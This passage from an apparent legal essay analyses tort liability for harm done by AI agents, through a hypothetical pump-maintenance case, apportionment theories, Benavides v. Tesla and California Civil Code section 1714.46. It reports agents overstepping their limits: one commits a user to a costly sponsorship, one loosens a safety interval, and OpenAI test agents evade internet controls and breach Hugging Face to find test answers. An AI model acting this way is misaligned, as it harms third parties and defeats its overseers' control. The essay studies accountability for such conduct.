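One of Yao's four test cases draws on a newspaper report from March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent wrote to people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed Heyneman to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

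Yao classifies the sponsorship as a means the agent chose to reach a goal Heyneman had set. The lack of authorisation does not by itself make it a frolic. A general request for meetings should not count as permission to spend a five-figure sum, so the court would ask whether the interface gave Heyneman a real chance to check the commitment before the agent made it. If the agent could agree to payment terms without a spending cap or a request for confirmation, the developer, the toolmaker or the deployer may be liable. If Heyneman had knowingly let the agent make payments at its own discretion, he may bear part of the loss.

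This result seems sensible, but the case is easier than the pump case. Heyneman was both the user and the person who lost money, and one log probably recorded everything that mattered. Yao also says only who "may" be liable and does not suggest percentages.

### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

Yao proposes a standard of care for developers with four requirements. The agent must describe any high-risk action and get a person's approval before taking it. When people are likely to rely on its advice, it must show how confident it is and where its information came from. It must periodically check that it is still pursuing what the user wants. And whoever controls the logging must keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed. A court could verify these requirements by looking at how a company built its system, without judging whether a particular output was reasonable.

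Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already ask permission for some operations. Yao objects that their checks respond to technical risk, such as running a command or using the network, but may not respond to legal risk. In the pump case, a permission system that looks only at the type of operation would treat tripling an inspection interval the same as correcting a typing error, because both are file edits.

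A customer can switch such checks off. Yao would have courts assign the customer more of the blame for an informed and specific choice to do so, but would not let that choice excuse every later act. If the maintenance firm had clicked "allow all edits" during setup, its share of the blame would go up, but the developer could still be liable if the agent treated that click as permission to change safety settings.

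Yao concedes that nobody has tested the standard and that people may get used to confirmation requests and approve them without thinking. The technician in the pump case, who served as this kind of human check, noticed the problem and approved it anyway.

### Two ways to calculate the shares

Kaiserman (2017), in *Partial Liability*, gives a way to calculate each share, which Yao does not. Tort liability is usually all or nothing, but Kaiserman argues that a defendant should be liable only to the degree that its wrongdoing contributed to the loss. In the article's example, drunk driving and a rainstorm both contribute to a crash. If the probability of a crash is 0.9 given the drunkenness and 0.2 given the rain, against the same background conditions, then the drunkenness contributed 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 percent, and the rain about 18 percent. (The article printed these results the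 wrong way round, and *Partial Liability—Corrigendum* (2017) reversed them.) The driver would owe 82 percent of the damages, and nobody would owe the rest.

In the pump case, suppose that the chance of an injury like the patient's is 3 in 1,000 when somebody carelessly lets a bad interval into the shared file. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000 when the second company's software has no check for strange entries, and also 1 in 1,000 when a technician approves such entries without querying them. On these invented figures, the maintenance firm owes 60 percent and the other two owe 20 percent each. A developer that took proper care owes nothing.

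Abrams's method of tracing back from the injury gives different shares, because the share of responsibility each party absorbs depends on its fault. Someone who meant to cause the harm absorbs all of it, and a blameless person absorbs none. A careless person usually absorbs only part, particularly if somebody further back made the danger worse than it appeared. In Abrams's example, a person uses too much of a cleaning product that is also more toxic than it should be, and part of the responsibility for the fumes passes back to the manufacturer.

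If the hospital was blameless, the first careless party found by tracing back from the injury is the technician, who could not have known that an unsupervised agent had set the interval. Suppose the technician's carelessness accounts for half of the responsibility and the second company's for half of the rest. The technician's employer then owes 50 percent, the second company 25 percent and the maintenance firm the other 25 percent. Abrams leaves open whether a court must keep tracing past a careless party, so a harsher court could stop at the technician.

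| | Kaiserman | Abrams, if approving was an act | Abrams, if approving was a failure to act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maintenance firm | 60% | 25% | 50% |
| Second company | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| Technician's employer | 20% | 50% | 0% in the end |

The last column comes from Abrams's treatment of omissions, which do not break causal chains and are not really part of them. If a guard falls asleep and a burglar robs the building, the owner can sue the guard, but the guard can recover the whole sum from the burglar. A technician who merely failed to stop a bad schedule is in the guard's position. The patient could still sue the technician's employer, which could recover what it paid from the two companies further back. So the share of the party closest to the patient could be half or nothing, depending on whether signing off a schedule counts as an act or an omission. Signing off is both,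 which is a serious weakness in the theory.

Kaiserman's method has a similar weakness, because somebody must decide which factors are causes and which are only background. If the worn part also counts as a cause, with a chance of 1 in 1,000, the maintenance firm's share drops to 50 percent, the other two owe about 17 percent each, and the patient receives nothing for the remaining 17 percent. It seems wrong to reduce the patient's damages because the pump wore out, when the purpose of inspections is to catch wear.

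The theories give different answers because Kaiserman measures how likely each party's wrong made the injury, while Abrams considers the order of events and how bad each party's conduct was. If the technician had wanted the patient to be hurt, Abrams would assign the technician all of the responsibility. Kaiserman's split would barely change, because a malicious approval is about as likely to lead to an injury as a lazy one.

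Abrams and Kaiserman also treat additional parties differently. If the pump had left the factory with a faulty part, Abrams would see two separate causal paths, and might assign 40 percent to the one through the part and 60 percent to the one through the schedule. The 60 percent would stay the same however many people had handled the schedule. Under Kaiserman's method, each additional careless reviewer would reduce everyone else's share, including the manufacturer's.

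American courts follow neither theory exactly. According to Abrams, they divide responsibility by causation when they can separate the harm into parts, and by fault when they cannot. A single injury to a single patient cannot be separated, so responsibility for it would be divided by fault.

### A jury's division between a driver and a carmaker

The federal case of *Benavides v. Tesla* illustrates how such a division works in practice. On 25 April 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

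Tesla said that McGee alone was to blame. The plaintiffs said that the car lacked three controls: a block on using Autopilot on that kind of road, a camera check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists these controls while arguing that Tesla did not need them. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom refused to treat McGee's admitted carelessness as decisive. She gave weight to his testimony that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision, according to Stempel's *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (2025).

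In August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The appeal was still pending in July 2026, when business groups and three state attorneys general filed briefs supporting Tesla.

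Abrams's method might produce these percentages, with a careless driver absorbing most of the responsibility and the rest passing back to the manufacturer. The Chamber's position is, in effect, that the driver absorbed all of it. But the verdict is weak evidence for any theory, because jurors do not have to explain their figures and may judge blame by instinct. The case was also much simpler than the pump case, because there were only two parties to compare and the crash came a few seconds after the mistake.

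Tesla had a third of the blame, but with punitive damages it owes about $243 million, almost twice the total compensation. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury punished Tesla so heavily after finding the driver primarily responsible. The attorneys general want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive part to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, or about $128 million. Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, so they need not match anyone's share of the harm. Still, a company deciding how much to spend on safety will look at the total it could owe.

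### What a log can prove

A log may show what an agent did but not why. The maintenance firm's log might record that the agent opened the file, replaced a 6 with an 18 and closed it. Yao's sorting questions mostly avoid this problem by design, because Yao thinks research on the inner workings of neural networks is too immature to serve as evidence in court. But the reason for the edit can affect how responsibility should be divided. If the agent treated inspections as just another expense, the developer might have prevented the edit by training it differently. If it copied the 18 from an out-of-date manual in the firm's files, the fault looks more like the firm's.

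The logs of different companies may also not connect. Even if all three had kept records for fourteen months, the firm's log would end when the agent saved the file, and the second company's would begin when its software imported a number, perhaps with no note of who had last changed it. The technician's record might show only an approval and a date. Yao's method works best on a single trail between a person and an agent, and Yao expects the evidence to get more complicated when agents pass work to each other. In the pump case, the evidence is already complicated with one agent, because most of the chain runs through ordinary software and people.

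The company that keeps the log is also often the one with the most to lose from it. In *Benavides*, Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist. An independent researcher recovered the data, and in October 2025 the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek. Yao proposes that courts presume missing or selective logs would have hurt the party that controlled them, and shift the burden of proof to that party. This should work against a developer that recorded too little, but it does not help when records are missing because neither of two companies had a duty to record what passed between them.

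### Collecting the money

Dividing liability can force the victim to collect from each party separately and bear the loss if one cannot pay. Suppose the patient's damages are $1 million and the court accepts the 60, 20 and 20 percent split. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share, so the patient must recover $600,000 from the maintenance firm and $200,000 from each of the other two companies. If the maintenance firm is bankrupt, the patient loses $600,000. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* faced this problem with the driver's share, about $86 million, which they could not collect from Tesla. The driver, McGee, was not a defendant at the trial because they had sued him separately and settled (Fortune, 2025).

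Joint and several liability solves most of this problem. Under this rule, each party liable for an indivisible harm owes the victim the whole amount, though the victim can collect it only once. The patient could recover the full $1 million from the second company, which could then claim $600,000 from the maintenance firm and $200,000 from the technician's employer. The percentages would affect only how the defendants divide the loss among themselves. The company that paid has a strong reason to find the others and demand their logs, and it is much better placed to do so than the patient.

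The cost falls on solvent defendants with small shares. With the maintenance firm bankrupt, the second company could pay $800,000 for 20 percent of the blame. Many American states have abolished or limited joint and several liability because of such results, while England keeps it as the general rule. When either the second company or the patient must bear the loss of a bankrupt company's share, the rule is easier to defend because only the second company was careless. It is harder to defend if victims routinely sue the richest company, which in AI cases will often be the developer, and leave it to recover what it can from the others.

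Kaiserman's principle is hard to reconcile with joint and several liability because it limits each defendant's liability to its own contribution. Abrams allows something like joint and several liability, in the form of backup liability. A remote party whose duty was to prevent the harm can be liable to the victim if the nearer wrongdoer cannot pay, and can then recover the whole sum from that wrongdoer rather than a percentage of it. The third Restatement rejects full recovery even when the nearer wrongdoer acted intentionally, and leaves each party to bear its own share.

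Under joint and several liability, the patient must still find at least one party, prove that it was careless and connect its carelessness to the injury. The technician's employer may be the easiest to find, because the technician's name is on the schedule. If the employer has to pay the whole $1 million and cannot trace the edit, it will have no one to claim the other parties' shares from.

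## Whether an AI agent's own choice breaks the chain

Under negligence, strict liability and apportionment, a company may have to pay for harm caused by the agent's edit. A defendant could argue that the agent's own choice was a superseding cause that broke the chain. In the pump case, the maintenance firm would say that it asked only for lower costs and that the agent decided by itself to triple an inspection interval. The developer would say much the same about its model. If a court accepted both arguments, the patient would have no claim against either company.

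The legal scholar Matthew Scherer suggested that a learning system's experiences "could be viewed as a superseding cause" of the harm it does. He reasoned that developers coach such a system more than they program it, and that it may keep learning from its owner and surroundings after the sale. On this view, those outside influences help cause whatever the system does wrong, and the developer cannot foresee them. Kowert (2017) reports this argument and replies to it in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*.

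In one of Kowert's examples, a robot butler learns racism from its owner and attacks a Black delivery driver. The owner's teaching comes between the developer's work and the injury. Nobody taught the agent in the pump case anything similar. If the model did not change after its release, any tendency to treat inspections as a cost came from the developer's training, and the firm's order to save money triggered it. The only remaining argument that the agent's choice broke the chain is that the agent was hard to predict.

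Kowert's main reply is that American courts have been abandoning superseding cause as a separate doctrine. Courts once held, almost automatically, that another person's deliberate wrong broke the causal chain. In a 1910 Kentucky case, the court held that a railway that had spilled gasoline would be liable if a man had carelessly set it alight while lighting a cigar, but not if he had lit it on purpose. Most courts now ask only whether the intervening act was foreseeable, not whether its details were. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting Corp.* (1980), a driver who had skipped his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into a construction site, where a man was badly burned. New York's highest court held that the contractor need not have anticipated the "precise manner" of the accident. Kowert expects courts to give the same answer to a developer who argues that nobody could have known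 exactly how the software would react.

On this account, an intervening act usually reduces a developer's share of the damages but does not eliminate it. This works when a person who behaved badly can take a percentage of the fault, as in each of Kowert's five examples. The approach fails when only the agent intervened, because a court cannot collect damages from software, and any percentage of fault it assigned to the agent would come out of the patient's compensation.

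A developer could also use unpredictability to deny that it was careless. Kowert points out that a state can foresee that drunk drivers will leave its roads, but does not have to redesign every curve to protect them. A developer might say that the only sure way to stop agents from surprising people is not to sell them. Kowert doubts that this would persuade a jury, because after an accident an expert can nearly always describe a small software change that would have prevented it.

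### Person, tool, animal or natural force

In Hart and Honoré's theory, a free, deliberate and informed human act breaks a causal chain. An AI agent is not human, so its choice would seem not to break the chain. But the theory dates from 1959, when no machine could plan. A defendant could argue that the quality of the choice matters, and that an agent weighing several ways to save money chooses much as a clerk does. The courts would then have to decide what an agent most resembles.

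If the agent resembles a person, it is like an employee of the firm it works for, and the firm would be vicariously liable for its torts. To avoid liability, the firm would need the court to treat the agent as a person when deciding causation and as a thing when deciding vicarious liability. Even if the court agreed, the agent's choice would probably not break the chain. The agent seems to fail two of Michael Moore's requirements for a choice to break the chain, because its motive came from the firm's order to save money and it was not trying to hurt a patient. The UK taskforce reached a similar conclusion by comparing agents to children.

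If the agent is a tool, the edit was the firm's own act, as if somebody there had typed the wrong number into a spreadsheet, and there is no second choice to break the causal chain. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, thinks the word "tool" no longer fits, because an agent can buy a train ticket as well as recommend a train. Calling the agent a tool also disadvantages the patient, because it draws attention to the user and away from the developer, who can then seem no more responsible for the harm than a knife maker is for a stabbing.

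An animal may be the closest comparison to an AI agent. It pursues its own ends, its keeper cannot fully predict it, and the law does not hold it responsible. In a 2001 opinion that Kowert quotes, Judge Richard Posner wrote that a zoo that lets a tiger escape cannot avoid liability by blaming the tiger, just as a hospital that fails to watch a suicidal patient cannot blame the patient. Someone with a duty to guard against certain behaviour cannot use that behaviour as an excuse, so Posner did not have to ask whether the tiger had chosen freely.

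If an AI agent is compared to an animal, liability depends on the kind of animal. At common law, the keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable for the harm it does, while the owner of a domestic animal is usually strictly liable only after learning that it is dangerous. An office agent seems closer to a domestic animal. A developer whose own tests had shown the agent loosening safety settings would then be like an owner who knows that their dog has bitten someone.

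Ordinary natural forces are the weakest legal excuse. Under the risk standard, a roofer who leaves a hole in a roof is liable for rain damage, because rain is the reason to close the hole, but not for damage from a meteorite that comes through it. Similarly, a firm that lets an agent edit safety files unsupervised would be liable for harm from a bad edit, because bad edits are the reason to supervise the agent.

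On each comparison, therefore, the agent's choice does not break the chain, at least in the pump case. The defendants' strongest remaining argument is that nobody could reasonably have expected what happened, which they could also argue if a person, a dog or the weather had intervened instead of the agent.

### The defence that California removed

The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Its definition of AI is broad enough to cover chatbots and driving software as well as agents. Defendants may still raise any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and show that someone else was partly at fault.

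The bill, AB 316, dealt with the autonomy defence, which nobody had yet tried. A legislative analysis in CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025) calls the bill "largely preemptive". AI companies had relied instead on free speech, on the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, or on gaps in the plaintiff's proof. Supporters did not want to spend years finding out whether the autonomy defence worked. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego complained that courts had taken 25 years to apply ordinary product liability to Amazon's marketplace. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed the bill, but no legislator voted against it in either house's final vote.

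The analysis gives the example of a company that skips safety tests on its navigation software to save money. A self-driving car using the software meets an unmarked road closure, accelerates instead of stopping, and injures a pedestrian. Under the new section, the pedestrian wins by showing that the design or the testing was flawed, and the company cannot use the software's "decision" as an excuse. The section does not create any liability, so the pedestrian must still show the flaw.

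The limits of the excuse are less clear. According to the analysis, the bill is meant to rule out the argument that an AI acted unforeseeably, yet its text expressly preserves evidence about foreseeability. A court would probably follow the text. The firm in the pump case could then no longer say, "The agent did this by itself", but it could say, "No reasonable firm would have expected an agent to do this". The same evidence could support both statements. However, a firm that knew its agents often loosened safety settings could truthfully make only the first statement.

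If the pump case arose in California, the main arguments would fare as follows.

| Argument | Who would make it | Result under section 1714.46 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent chose the interval by itself, and its choice was the real cause | Maintenance firm, developer | Lost |
| The jury should assign part of the fault to the agent | Maintenance firm, developer | Probably lost, since it is the same argument in percentages |
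| Nobody could have expected an agent to lengthen a safety interval | Maintenance firm, developer | Survives |
| A human reviewer would have let the same edit through | Maintenance firm | Survives |
| The technician's approval broke the chain | Maintenance firm, developer | Survives |
| The second company's software should have rejected the entry | Maintenance firm, developer | Survives, as evidence of another party's fault |
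| The company tested or supervised the agent with reasonable care | Maintenance firm, developer | Survives |
| The company owed this patient no duty | Developer | Survives |

The section may not apply to the second company, because its software copied an entry from one file to another. Copying involves no inference, so the software probably does not count as AI. The company could still blame the maintenance firm's agent, but this would not help much, because the company's own failure to check the entry would remain a factual cause of the injury.

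The section does little for the patient here, because it bars only an argument that was already weak, and the defendants can still make their better ones. It would matter more if an agent did something bizarre that had little to do with its instructions, since a judge might then be tempted to treat the agent as an independent wrongdoer.

### The Hugging Face incident

The first large test of these ideas came from an accident during safety research. In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal tests of how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what they could do. The agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for millions of developers, to look for the answers to their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road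 ahead* (2026) called the episode a "warning shot" and said that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The group alleged that about 700 agents had taken part in the breach, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026) notes that CNBC described the suit as apparently the first public case of its kind against an AI developer. LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime statute and relies on section 1714.46 to stop the company from blaming its agents. "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents," the group wrote in its complaint. It is asking for an order forbidding OpenAI to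 enter other people's computers without permission, directly or through agents, and is not seeking damages.

OpenAI replied that the breach was a serious incident and that it had acted in response, but called the suit "completely without merit". No ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

Section 1714.46 bars a defence about who caused the harm, but it does not help prove what the company knew. The company's knowledge may matter more, because the computer crime statute applies to someone who knowingly gets into a system without permission. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins made the same point about hacking law in general in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, and noted that OpenAI might not have intended to attack Hugging Face.

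One of LASST's two answers, according to Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, is that OpenAI's officers or employees caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding finding out. OpenAI says that an internal team had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May, but that the leaders who dealt with a security alert on 5 July had not grasped its significance. That could amount to carelessness rather than knowledge.

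The other answer is that the agents acted knowingly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint cites outside investigators who found that some agents had described the conduct as "out of scope and unethical" in their recorded reasoning. This answer is in tension with the rest of the case, because LASST wants the court to treat the agents as having a state of mind when that helps to prove a violation, but as mere instruments of the company when OpenAI tries to blame them. Courts often attribute human employees' knowledge to their employer in a similar way, but employees are legal persons and AI agents are not.

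LASST must also show an injury of its own, because it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the breach. OpenAI could reply that the group chose to do this work, which would put a free, deliberate and informed human act between the agents and the injury. Hugging Face would not have this difficulty, but it has not joined the suit. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for remedies including $100 million worth of computing resources, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

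On 14 October, eight state attorneys general also cited the breach as one of their examples when they sued OpenAI, mainly for claiming that its products were safe. Iowa added a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

Even a clear ruling against OpenAI would settle only part of the pump case. The intrusion took a few days, and no outside company or technician had to act on the agents' work before Hugging Face suffered harm. The ruling could therefore decide whether a company is responsible for what its agents choose to do, but not whether it is still responsible after fourteen months and mistakes by two other parties.

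### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Journalists, politicians and AI companies have often called the agents "rogue". In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object that the word draws attention to the software and away from the people who ran it. They list what OpenAI's staff did. An internal team saw signs of disallowed internet access on 26 May but did not stop anything. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff advised that the tests could continue. After a more serious alert on 5 July, the company made partial repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, three days before the intrusion into Hugging Face began. It did not shut down the last of the models until the end of the month.

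Nguyen and colleagues conclude that investigators should start from these decisions. They argue that anyone who starts by asking why a model behaved as it did risks "building the company's defense for it". They also deny that a model's output reflects any independent intent or knowledge. If a court agreed, LASST would have to drop its claim that the agents acted knowingly and instead prove what OpenAI's people knew.

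Others worry more about playing down what the agents did. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the breach as the first publicly known case in which an autonomous system of AI agents designed and carried out such an attack, and complains that few people seem ready to acknowledge the implications. The two positions are more compatible than their supporters suggest, because human decisions could have made the intrusion possible even if no human directed it. A negligence claim can rest on those decisions without showing that anyone directed the intrusion.

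The critics are right about where a court should look for carelessness, but they go too far in discouraging questions about the model, because a court cannot decide what precautions were reasonable without knowing how the agents tended to behave. Calling an agent "rogue" also does not always help the company. In the state suits, the danger of rogue agents is evidence against OpenAI because the company had called its products trustworthy. Each published account of agents exceeding their instructions also makes the next incident easier to foresee. After OpenAI's report, a developer will find it hard to tell a jury that nobody could have expected an agent to break rules in pursuit of a goal.

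In the pump case, "rogue" would be a poor description of the agent, because it pursued the goal the firm had set, with access the firm had given it. The decisions worth investigating are the order to cut costs and the lack of a reviewer.

### People who act after the agent

Section 1714.46 does not stop a defendant from blaming a person who acted later. Some of the hardest cases involve people who harm themselves. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot after her 14-year-old son took his own life in 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to go ahead. The company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury decided whether the boy's own act had broken the causal chain.

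The same causal question arises with a chatbot that only talks, though such a chatbot is not an agent. Under Moore's requirements, a distressed child is too young for their choice to break the causal chain. The family has a harder case when an adult dies by suicide. The hospital Posner discusses is liable because its job was to watch over suicidal patients, so the family would have to show that the chatbot's maker also had a duty to guard against self-harm.

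Plaintiffs in California are now trying to show this. The Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group that helped file the first suits against Character.AI, and other lawyers have brought a series of cases against OpenAI. In one of them, the group calls a ChatGPT user's death a foreseeable result of releasing inadequately tested products on a large scale. That case joined a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco in February 2026, and the group expects four suits it filed in October to join as well.

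The defendant has a better argument when someone deliberately wrongs another person. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients. According to her complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), he could not have produced so many such documents so quickly without ChatGPT. If he acted freely, he fits Hart and Honoré's description of someone at whom the search for a cause stops. Under section 449 of the second Restatement, OpenAI could still be liable if this kind of misuse was one of the hazards that made its design careless.

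In the English criminal case *R v Chail* (2023), the later actor took all the blame. A mentally ill man told an AI companion that he meant to assassinate the Queen, and the chatbot praised the plan and assured him that he could do it. Police later found him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence and arrested him. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but sentenced the man without reaching a conclusion about the chatbot's culpability. Krook argues that a human friend who had said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory.

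The technician in the pump case did not act so deliberately, and is more like the man with the cigar in the Kentucky gasoline case. But *Braun v. New Hope Township* (2002), which Kowert describes, is a useful precedent for the deployer. A farmer broke a "road closed" sign with a tractor. The township put the sign back at the side of the road instead of the middle, and lower than before, and a month later somebody had an accident there. The South Dakota Supreme Court held that the township's careless repair was a superseding cause, so the farmer was not liable.

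The deployer would say that the technician, like the township, had a chance to fix the danger and failed. The patient would answer that the township knew the sign was down and took over the job of fixing it, while the technician didn't know that an agent had changed the interval. The deployer's comparison would be much stronger if the hospital had paid the technician specifically to check agents' edits. Courts that follow *Derdiarian* would leave the question to a jury.

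An agent may also hire the people who act after it. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents offer people money for physical tasks. One agent advertised for somebody to meet its user outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. An agent could split a harmful plan into errands that each look harmless, so that nobody who carries one out knows what it is for.

Under an old rule of criminal law, someone who tricks a postman into delivering poison is as guilty as if he had delivered it himself, and the postman is an innocent agent. When an AI agent tricks the helper, nobody can be convicted under this rule, because the helper did not know and the software has no guilty mind. The software's user may have asked for something legal. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harm done by machines that nobody fully controls.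 Krook would fill the gap by making users and hired helpers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and by creating strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm. This seems harsh on the helpers, who may have less information than anyone else involved.

The gap is narrower in civil law, which can impose liability for carelessness without a guilty mind. Suppose the agent in the pump case could not access the shared file and paid a freelancer to edit it, describing the change as a routine correction. The freelancer acted freely and deliberately but was not informed, so the act would not break the chain on Hart and Honoré's theory, and the patient could still sue the maintenance firm for failing to supervise its agent. If the agent had explained that the file set inspection intervals for hospital pumps and that the change was meant to save money, a freelancer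 who went ahead would carry more of the blame. A company therefore has a legal as well as a moral reason to make its agents tell the people they hire what the work is for.

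## Whether the passage of time should weaken or end responsibility

A company that cannot blame its agent's choice may still point to the fourteen months between the edit and the injury. Delay can help a defendant because a court may treat the careless act as too old to be the proximate cause, the evidence may have disappeared, or the deadline for suing may have passed.

All three problems came up in a New Hampshire case about lightning rods, *White v. Schnoebelen*. An installer fitted the rods in July 1930, and in September 1937 lightning struck the buildings and set them on fire. The manufacturer, which was responsible for the installer's work under a state licensing law, argued that the six-year limit for negligence claims began at installation and ended before the fire. The court disagreed, because nobody has a negligence claim until the harm occurs. If a careless act endangered twenty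 people, it would be absurd to give all of them a right to sue at once and then take it away from those who escaped injury.

The judges compared causation to a bridge between the carelessness and the harm. The bridge is usually short, but it can be long if it is unbroken. They accepted that a long delay may make an unbroken connection difficult or even impossible to prove. The owner had enough proof and won. It included evidence that the foot of one rod stood among dry rocks when it should have reached permanently moist soil.

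### Delay and proximate cause

Section 433 of the second Restatement lists three considerations for deciding whether careless conduct was a substantial factor in a harm: the other factors that contributed, whether the conduct set off forces that were still active when the harm occurred, and lapse of time. According to the official comment, a long delay makes it more likely that other causes have taken over. But if the conduct was clearly still a substantial factor, delay alone does not stop it from being a legal cause, however long the delay.

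In *Firman v. Sacia* (1958), Judge Hughes of the New York Supreme Court wrote that lapse of time "standing alone" does not prevent an act from being a proximate cause, though other causes are very likely to intervene over a long period. A driver had allegedly injured a three-year-old boy through carelessness in February 1950. In March 1957 the boy shot another child with a rifle, and that child's lawyers argued that the injury had left the boy unable to control his actions. The claim failed because no driver could have foreseen the shooting.

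Courts have also found much shorter gaps too long. In *American Truck Leasing, Inc. v. Thorne Equipment Co* (Superior Court of Pennsylvania, 1991), a fire that started in trash on a vacant property damaged an elevator shaft across the street. The next day, a contractor was demolishing the shaft when part of it fell on another company's buildings and vehicles. The court held that the property owner's carelessness was too far removed "factually and chronologically" from this damage.

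Another Pennsylvania case involved two drivers who may have been racing before they turned a corner. One slowed down, and the other overtook illegally and hit an oncoming car less than half a mile later. Judge Perezous dismissed the claim against the slower driver, quoting an earlier opinion that time and distance eventually "mandate a cut-off point for liability", even though only a minute or so can have passed. In both Pennsylvania cases somebody else had acted in between, which explains the results much better than the length of the delay.

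In the pump case, the deployer would compare the edit to the trash, which did no harm until something set it alight. Section 433 favours a defendant who created a situation that was "harmless unless acted upon by other forces", and the deployer could say that wear was such a force. The patient would answer that the new interval was never dormant, because it cancelled one inspection in the sixth month and another in the twelfth, both meant to catch wear.

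The third Restatement dropped the substantial factor test in 2010, and Massachusetts's highest court has since found the reasons persuasive, as Garmisa (2021) reports. Section 433 had included lapse of time as part of that test. A court that applies the risk standard instead has little reason to consider how much time passed, except as evidence of whether the original danger had ended.

Delay alone does not seem to be a reason to reduce responsibility. Suppose a maintenance firm's edit affects two patients' pumps in the same way, and one pump fails after seven months and the other after fourteen because it had a slightly better part. The firm did the same thing to both patients. Reducing its liability to the second patient would reward the firm for a better part that someone else made.

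### Proof after decades of delay

Fourteen months is short compared with the delays in some disease cases. The law has changed its rules of proof for a few kinds of latent harm, meaning harm that exists or is set in motion long before anyone can detect it.

The best-known American change came from the Supreme Court of California in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Between 1941 and 1971, drug companies sold DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriages. It could cause cancer in the daughters of women who took it, but only after at least ten or twelve years. Judith Sindell was one of these daughters and did not know who had made her mother's pills. About 200 companies had made the drug, pharmacists filled prescriptions with whatever brand they had in stock, and the companies kept no records of patients.

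California already had a rule for uncertainty about who caused an injury. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and one of their shots hit his eye. Nobody could tell whose shot it was, so the court required each hunter to prove it was not his. Neither could, so both were liable for the whole injury. Sindell could not use this rule directly, because only five of the 200 companies were part of the appeal and the one that made her mother's pills might not have been among them.

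The court therefore used market share as a measure of probability. If the plaintiff sues companies that together sold a "substantial" share of DES, each must pay a percentage of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills that injured her. One company had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 daughters each have damages of $1 million and each sue companies A, B and C.

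| Company | Market share | Pays each daughter | Pays in total | Harm its pills caused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | $500,000 | $50 million | About $50 million |
| B | 25% | $250,000 | $25 million | About $25 million |
| C | 15% | $150,000 | $15 million | About $15 million |
| Companies not sued | 10% | $0 | $0 | About $10 million |

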